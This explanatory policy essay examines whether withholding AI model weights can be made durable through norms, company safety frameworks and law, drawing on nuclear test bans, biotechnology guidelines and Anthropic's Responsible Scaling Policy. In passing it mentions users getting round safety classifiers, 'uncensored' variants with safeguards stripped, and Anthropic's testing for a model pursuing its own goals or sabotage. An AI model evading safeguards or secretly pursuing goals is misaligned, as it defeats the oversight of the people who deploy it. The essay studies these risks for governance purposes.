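# Writing AI Release Restraint into Company Policy and Law

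## What is release restraint, and what would make it durable?

Release restraint is an AI developer's decision to withhold a model, delay it or limit who can use it because of the harm it could do. It matters most for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Companies have written duties about dangerous models into their own safety frameworks, which are published documents stating which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when its models reach them. Such duties also appear in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, in the EU AI Act, and in state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Policies and laws of these kinds can also contain open-source exemptions, which free openly published models from some or all of the duties on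 closed ones. These exemptions reflect the opposite norm, that developers should publish their weights.

### Weights and the ways of releasing them

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, prints the first few weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which are numbers such as 0.0005 and 0.0012. A program of under 300 lines multiplies the weights by other numbers that represent the user's words, and the result encodes the model's answer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the output is close to a target, usually the next word of a text. Fine-tuning is the same process starting from a finished model, so it takes very little computing. One group fine-tuned the Chinese model Qwen 2 for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the model's answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang changed completely.

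Howard uses "release" only for handing over weights and calls running a service "deployment". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, uses "release" for the whole range of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one that anyone can download together with its training data. The wider sense is more useful here because a developer can show restraint at any point short of download.

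| Access | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Limited partners | Early use by chosen organisations | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | End the access, unless partners hold copies |
| Hosted access | A website or an app | Midjourney | Filter, monitor, update, switch off |
| API access | A connection through which outside software can query the model | Claude 4 | The same, and cap each customer's use |
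| Open-weight | A copy of the weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Offer a newer version |
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | GPT-J | Offer a newer version |

Everything above the open-weight row counts as closed. A model can be open-weight without being open source. Meta, for example, releases the weights of its Llama models but attaches restrictive licence terms and does not release the training code.

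Developers can move down the table in steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and used the intervals to study possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access first, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days later. A newer variant gives defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, before the public could. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that Mozilla used this access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with the previous model. The same paper models the release as a game between a developer, attackers and defenders, and puts the best head start at about 168 days. That figure depends heavily on the paper's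 calibration, but it illustrates that temporary restraint can succeed if it lasts as long as the danger.

### Why one lapse is enough

A developer that hosts its model can update the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down, but it loses all of these powers once users have downloaded the weights (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Governments can use this control too. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A directive could not block access to copies already downloaded to private disks around the world.

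Takedowns help a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters many casual users. Determined users will find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a model it has published, because nobody has to install the fix. Safeguards inside the weights are easy to remove as well. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face alone.

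A company can reverse a decision to withhold a model's weights, but not a decision to publish them. Restraint therefore has to hold in every quarter and under every chief executive. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5% chance of publishing in any one quarter. The chance that it holds out for three years is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. If three developers have comparable models and decide independently, the chance that all three hold out falls to about 16%. Even if a developer never decides to publish, the weights can leak through theft or a partner's carelessness.

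### Habit, norm, promise and law

A developer whose model can break into most company networks might keep the weights on its own servers for any of four different kinds of reasons.

A company that withholds its model weights may be acting from habit. It sells access, has never published weights, and nobody there has thought about it much. Solaiman found that large companies were closing their models in the years up to 2022, and lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse among the motives for withholding parts of a system. A habit based on revenue ends when releasing the weights would earn more. Strictly speaking, this habit is not release restraint, because fear of harm plays no part in it.

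When restraint is a norm, breaking it also brings disapproval. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, distinguished from other rules by its "oughtness". In this version, the developer's staff and its peers believe that a responsible laboratory does not publish such a model. The developer can still publish, but it will be expected to explain why. Such explanations are good evidence that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which acknowledged the emerging norm against land mines by justifying its own in Korea.

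If the developer promises in its safety framework not to publish the weights of any model above a stated level of hacking skill, critics can compare its conduct with that promise. But the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes the equivalent among states, where a non-binding instrument supports moral claims and political pressure but not legal claims or remedies.

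When a statute forbids publishing a model, the developer cannot amend the wording, and a regulator or court decides whether the model is covered. Abbott and colleagues observe that once a rule is law, it is no longer legitimate to argue purely from interest or power. The developer has to argue about the rule's text, purpose and exceptions.

These four companies ordinarily look the same from outside because they all keep their model weights on their own servers. They differ only when they want to publish the weights. A long record of withholding models is therefore weak evidence that a company's restraint will last.

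### How norms spread and how they weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals called norm entrepreneurs persuade others to adopt a norm, usually from within an organisation. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant did this for the protection of the wounded in war. New norms always compete with older ones, and release restraint competes with a strong norm of openness, which the research groups EleutherAI and BigScience made a founding principle.

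If enough actors accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades. Governments then adopt it without much pressure at home, because they want to conform, look legitimate and be well thought of. Tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before the cascade, campaigners usually get the norm into specific rules and organisations, which define what counts as a violation, though suffrage cascaded without this. In the last stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, people comply almost automatically and stop debating the norm.

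The theory is about states, and applying it to AI developers raises one serious difficulty. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a cascade doesn't need every state, but it does need the "critical" ones, those without which the norm's purpose fails. The ban on land mines spread although the United States stayed out, and each country that gave up its mines still made some ground safer. But if a single holdout publishes the weights of a model comparable to those that others withhold, the capability becomes available to everyone, so any developer able to do that is critical.

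Norms also erode, though not from a breach alone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, hold that a norm is eroding when breaches become widespread and the people subject to the norm no longer call them breaches. They separate disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. Two laboratories that disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous enough to withhold are arguing about application, and may leave the norm clearer than they found it. A laboratory that says developers should publish weights whatever the model can do is disputing the norm's validity. In their cases, arguments over application strengthened the international responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, while the dispute over the whaling ban shifted to validity and weakened the ban.

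Scholars disagree about how challenges to norms end. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, studied six cases and concluded that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm dies if its surroundings change, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives in a narrower form. This suggests that a rule naming an exact capability threshold would be vulnerable, because the field changes monthly. *Why norms rarely die* argues that norms seldom disappear and instead acquire exceptions or are replaced by other norms. The disagreement stems partly from measurement. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, find that researchers variously judge a norm's strength by its legal character, by compliance or by agreement about it. The disagreement matters less for release restraint, because a norm with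 an exception wide enough to let a dangerous model through has failed for that model even if the norm survives.

### Three dimensions of legalisation

"Law" and "promise" are rough categories, and real instruments fall between them. Abbott and colleagues measure the differences on three scales that can vary independently.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. It ranges from commitments whose parties expressly deny any intention to be bound, through duties with escape clauses, to unconditional duties. Most arms control treaties have an escape clause that lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A competitor clause, which makes a developer's duty depend on what its rivals do or have released, similarly weakens a commitment.

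Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly", which leaves someone to decide later what counts as reckless. Similarly, a commitment by the imagined developer not to publish any model that passes a named hacking test is more precise than a commitment not to publish "unsafe" models.

Delegation means that a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule. It matters most when the wording is vague, because without a third party, the people who want to publish also decide what "unsafe" means. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no such authority.

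Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude from the concept both what a rule requires and whether anyone obeys it. A statute can score high on all three scales and require only that a company post a document on its website. Whether harder law produces more restraint is a separate, causal question.

### Four tests of durability

Whether a company policy or statute can keep dangerous weights private depends on its content and reach as well as its legal form. The same four questions can be used to assess both.

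1. Does it forbid release, or only require disclosure? CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, assess risks, mitigate them and publish the framework. A developer might meet every one and still publish its weights, unless the duty to mitigate is strict enough to stop it.

2. Who can change it, and how fast? Abbott and colleagues borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the distinction between primary rules, which tell people what to do, and secondary rules, which include the powers to change the primary ones. A company's leadership may be able to rewrite its policy in an afternoon, while a legislature needs a majority. State laws also face preemption, their displacement by federal law on the same matter.

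3. Does it survive a rival's release? Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. The second company can then argue that its own release adds little "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what existing models already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such small additions can accumulate into a large one.

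4. Does it cover the developers most likely to publish? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese, among the important providers of open weights, alongside Meta and, since August 2025, OpenAI, and puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Howard makes the matching point about companies that sell only hosted access: a law against releasing weights costs them next to nothing, because they were not going to release them.

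## Why might writing restraint into rules make it last, and why might it not?

Rules about AI models are too new to show whether written restraint lasts, but other fields have longer records. Governments have suspended nuclear tests, biologists have paused their own experiments, chemical companies have promised to pollute less, and some Israeli day-care centres once fined parents who collected their children late.

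### Assurance that rivals are bound too

A developer may be willing to withhold a model only while it trusts its rivals to do the same. A shared rule can give it reason to trust them. The nuclear powers tried a loose rule of this kind, then a binding one within five years.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did too. All three ran last-minute tests that autumn before the moratorium began.

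Only their own statements bound the three governments, and those statements had conditions. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. In an AI developer's policy, the same wording would be a competitor clause. France was preparing its first bomb, and its officials replied the next day that the Soviet promise did not oblige France to cancel anything, according to *French Bomb*, another Papers Past report. That December Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). France tested in the Sahara in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet delegate in Geneva warned that more French tests might oblige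 the Soviet Union to resume, according to *Test Ban Talks* (1961) in the Christchurch *Press*.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. Four days later Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, cited the Soviet explosions and ordered American underground tests to resume. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

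The French tests were probably more a pretext than a cause. US intelligence analysts assessed the Soviet decision that same month in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They thought that the Soviet military wanted tests for its missile defence work, that the Berlin crisis supplied a political motive, and that crews had been preparing the test sites for many months. They also thought that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When that did not happen, the Soviet Union went ahead anyway, so the fear of blame had delayed its tests by a few months at most.

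The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963, and the three powers have kept to it. Its legal form may explain why it outlasted the informal promise that the same governments had abandoned after less than three years, but the treaty also banned less. It allowed underground testing because the negotiators could not agree on how to check for it. Washington considered eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil sufficient, and Kennedy would have accepted six or even five, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three. Atmospheric tests needed no inspectors because each side could detect the other's from outside its territory. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments.

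A later moratorium further weakens the case for writing restraint into law. The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it and that it is still not in force, yet the largest nuclear powers have kept a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s. India and Pakistan broke that moratorium in 1998, and the others did not follow. Unlike in 1958, monitoring can now detect a test above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, according to Burr and Montford. The moratorium may not survive much longer, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

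Restraint seems to have lasted in these cases because breaches were visible and there was an acceptable substitute for the forbidden act. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would meet both conditions. Everyone can see when a developer has published weights, and the developer could still sell hosted access to the model, much as the superpowers could still develop warheads through underground testing.

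The comparison with nuclear test limits fails because a breach has different consequences. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific. Neither country had signed the test ban treaty, but the air was still cleaner because the superpowers had. No Chinese test gave anyone else a working bomb, whereas publishing a model's weights gives others a working model. The superpowers were also able to break their testing moratorium and agree to a treaty two years later, but restraint can't be restored for a model whose weights are already public.

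### A body that keeps the rule up to date

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The signatories had no authority over anyone, but other biologists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions.

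The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned those precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each class of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. They also required weakened strains of bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and they banned a few classes of experiment. An advisory committee interpreted the guidelines and proposed revisions. The NIH could withdraw money from anyone who ignored them, as it did from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

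The committee mostly used its power to loosen the rules. Years of experiments produced no sign of the feared harm, and between 1978 and the early 1980s revisions moved most work to the lowest containment levels or exempted it. In 2019 the NIH also ended the committee's review of individual gene therapy trials. Most of the restraint that Berg's letter asked for is therefore gone, but the guidelines still exist and laboratories still follow them. If the experiments on the 1974 list had been banned permanently, biologists would probably have lost respect for the ban within a few years.

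Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues from the history of the torture prohibition that violations can also help develop a norm when international institutions deal with them. The Cline case had a somewhat similar effect, because it established that the rules on gene therapy applied to doctors who went abroad.

AI developers are in a similar position to the biologists of 1974, because nobody knows exactly which models are too dangerous to publish. A standing committee could keep a precise rule from becoming obsolete by moving the threshold as evidence came in. But the biologists were lucky that their evidence kept suggesting that the research was safe, and they could tighten containment again if a relaxation proved to be a mistake. A committee that wrongly cleared a model's weights for publication could only apply the lesson to the next model. The NIH also had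 the advantage of paying for much of the research it regulated. Companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the leading AI developers would be in the same position, because they raise most of their money from investors and customers.

### Pledges without penalties

An industry association can write a rule, get every member to adopt it and still change nothing. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in October 1989. The 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands, and the share of the public who viewed the industry favourably had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Members had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. By the late 1990s the association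 had not expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that US manufacturers must report to the federal government, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured the gap:

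$$RE_{it} = E_{it} - (\alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}s_{it}^2)$$

Here $E_{it}$ is the weighted emissions of facility $i$ in year $t$, $s_{it}$ is its size, and the bracketed part is the prediction for branch $j$ in that year. A positive result means the facility is dirtier than its peers.

Dirtier, larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but King and Lenox were cautious about this result because it lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that the programme had not helped. Yet the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a chart of members' emissions alone could easily have made the programme look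 successful.

The slow improvement has at least two possible explanations. Poor performers may have joined because membership made them look like everyone else. Or the companies with the hardest plants to clean may have joined to learn from the others, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to rule out the second explanation. They used pressures on a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a participant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, participants did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis,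 taking part raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7–9%, which is more than the average plant's reduction in a year.

The programme made certification by outside auditors mandatory in 2005, but two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

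The American nuclear power industry seems to have had more success with its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the government regulator behind it. The institute twice showed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said more generally that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules.

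A promise not to publish dangerous weights is easier to police than a promise to pollute less. King and Lenox needed ten years of federal data to find the laggards among chemical companies, whereas a new set of weights on a public website is obvious. It is harder to see whether a developer tested a model thoroughly before calling it safe to publish. If a pledge has no penalties, testing is where companies are most likely to skimp, and a signatory can gain a reputation for care without the expense. The damage from one laggard would also be harder to contain than in the chemical industry, where one company's slow improvement did not undo the reductions at the others.

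### Penalties that become prices

A small penalty for breaking a rule can do harm. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were 10 or more minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without giving a reason.

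| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high in the four weeks after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not be sure what would happen if they were late too often, or whether the centre might expel the child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still believed this after it was withdrawn. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents at first saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should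 not abuse. Once there was a charge, they saw it as a service they could buy as often as they liked, and they still saw it that way after the charge ended.

Both explanations could apply to a developer. Suppose a law sets a fine of $10 million for publishing a model above some threshold, and the company expects publication to be worth $100 million. Before the law, its board had to consider an uncertain backlash, perhaps including resignations, lost customers and much harsher legislation. Now the board has a figure, and an executive can say the company is willing to pay it. If the first enforcement case ends in a token penalty, every other developer also learns how mild the regulator is. Repealing the law might not restore the earlier caution, though four weeks of day-care data are weak evidence for a claim about legislation.

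Companies differ from parents in two ways that make the result less worrying. Many companies already treat legal penalties as costs, so a fine may displace less of a sense of duty. Their penalties can also be larger and harder to budget for. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a big enough fine would reduce lateness. Lateness fell when a French city based its charge for collecting children late on the parents' income and the length of the delay, and kept the option of excluding the child. The nearest equivalents for an AI developer would be a fine that grows with the company's revenue and a power to block a release. The power to block matters more than the fine for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

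### Rules that record what would have happened anyway

Even if the penalties are right and every developer complies, the rule may not be the reason they comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. They largely accepted other researchers' finding that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement therefore doesn't matter much.

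An agreement's depth is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. Easy compliance with shallow agreements is therefore little evidence of whether a deep one would hold.

Self-interest played some part in the test ban negotiations. In 1958 a White House panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, and that a ban would leave it with important technical advantages. A country that leads an arms race has its own reasons to freeze it, just as a developer with the best closed model has commercial reasons to support limits on publishing weights. The 1963 treaty required more of the superpowers than that comparison suggests, because they gave up a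 kind of test they had used heavily and moved to more expensive underground tests. But they reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban, because they could not agree on them.

Full compliance with an AI rule may not show that the rule restrains anyone, because developers may sign only if they would have complied anyway, and may agree only to limits that don't yet affect them. Suppose ten developers promise not to publish any model above a certain level of hacking skill. Eight have never published weights, and the other two have no model near that level. After two years, compliance is 100%, but the promise has had no effect. If one of the two then reached that level, stood to gain from publishing and decided not to, that decision would be better evidence of restraint than all the preceding compliance.

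Even then, the developer might have held back for other reasons, such as a new plan to sell access. Researchers usually address this problem by comparing similar companies with and without the rule, or the same company before and after it. King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies and still found too few that changed status. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier, and they face many of the same pressures at the same time. The internal record of a decision is likely to be more informative than any regression. Historians can partly explain why the nuclear moratorium failed because governments have declassified the memoranda and intelligence estimates. Without similar access to a developer's deliberations, outsiders can see that it withheld a model but can only guess whether a rule made the difference.

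### Legal form under attack

A written rule may matter most when somebody wants to get rid of it. Panke and Petersohn find that challengers attack a norm by breaking it when it is not embedded in a system of international negotiation. When it is, opponents can argue for a change first. For many norms this affects only how a dispute begins, but the difference is large for a norm against releasing model weights. A developer that argues against the norm in a committee still has its weights on its own servers, while one that breaks the norm has published them.

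Writing a norm into law does not guarantee that it will last, however. A 1936 protocol, which most naval powers joined, forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety, except where a ship refused to stop or resisted. The rule was binding and quite precise, and it had no expiry date. Germany abandoned it soon after war began in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Panke and Petersohn treat the norm as dead. *Why norms rarely die* disputes that verdict, but the rule gave merchant crews little protection during the Second World War.

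The whaling ban had a treaty and a standing commission, but the dispute over its validity still weakened it. The treaty did make Japan's departure public. Japan gave notice, left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, it had no such procedure to follow. It prepared its test sites for months and announced its decision only days before the first explosion. The 1963 test ban treaty, in the text published by the National Archives, requires any party that wants to leave to give three months' notice.

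Three months' notice would not have prevented the Soviet tests, and it might not stop a determined developer. But notice matters more for model weights than it did for bombs, because any government, customer or member of the developer's staff who wants to prevent publication has to act before the files go online.

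## Do developers' own safety frameworks bind them?

Some laws now require certain developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, but the developer still chooses most of the wording. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's policy is the best case to study because the company publishes a list of changes to it, and because in February 2026 the company removed the policy's strongest promise.

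### If a model can do this, the company must do that

A developer's safety framework sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs. Unless it also requires the developer to halt deployment or training when a model passes the threshold before the safeguards are ready, it is only a plan for safety work. Under early versions of Anthropic's framework, the company would neither deploy such a model nor continue training it.

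Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. ASL-3 is mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It includes security controls that make the weights harder to steal, and classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company runs the classifiers itself, so they would not protect a downloaded copy. A company that promises to keep such classifiers on a model has in effect promised not to publish its weights, even if its framework doesn't mention publication.

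Anthropic found it harder than expected to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company chose caution in doubtful cases and switched on ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

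Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. If that is right, the framework changed what the company did. But Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for other companies and at reasonable cost, so this was a fairly shallow commitment in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The commitment has always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version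 set a much weaker condition, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to regulate.

| Version | In force from | Changes that bear on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready |
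| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same pause with a wider exception; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No requirement for ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; new Risk Reports and Roadmap |
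| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit freedom to pause anyway |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's outside trustees to request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another new threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff entitled to fully unredacted reports |

Some of these changes loosened a rule at about the time it began to constrain the company. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the deadline to six months because rushing made the tests worse. The May 2025 change came in the month when Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users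 getting round the safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

The change to the threshold for automated AI research is harder to dismiss. Under version 2.2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but added that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did, however, publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage on the same day as its judgement, as it had earlier promised to do for models of that strength.

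### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the new approach to a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses development to build safeguards while the rest continue without any, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

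Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments to act, but the thresholds were not clear and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness. Some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to need were also beyond what any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND ranks the security of model weights and describes its top level, which should withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

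The collective action problem is a poor argument for publishing weights, whether or not it is a good one against pausing development. A developer that keeps its weights private can still train models, sell access to them and do safety research, so it need not fall far behind its competitors. The problem applies when restraint means not building a model or not offering it to customers at all.

### What took the pause's place

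Anthropic still commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections, or others at least as strong, on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It moved more demanding measures into a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect model weights against theft by states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to delay models in a few situations that depend on what its competitors do.

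The new version also introduced two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and expressly not hard commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding ways around its classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The early finish could mean that the Roadmap helped staff focus on the work, or that the goal was not very ambitious.

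The other publication is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. When a report describes a safeguard, the company must either follow it as described or disclose noteworthy departures. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. This is mostly a duty to disclose, and it leaves Anthropic room to weaken a safeguard as long as it reports the change in a later Risk Report.

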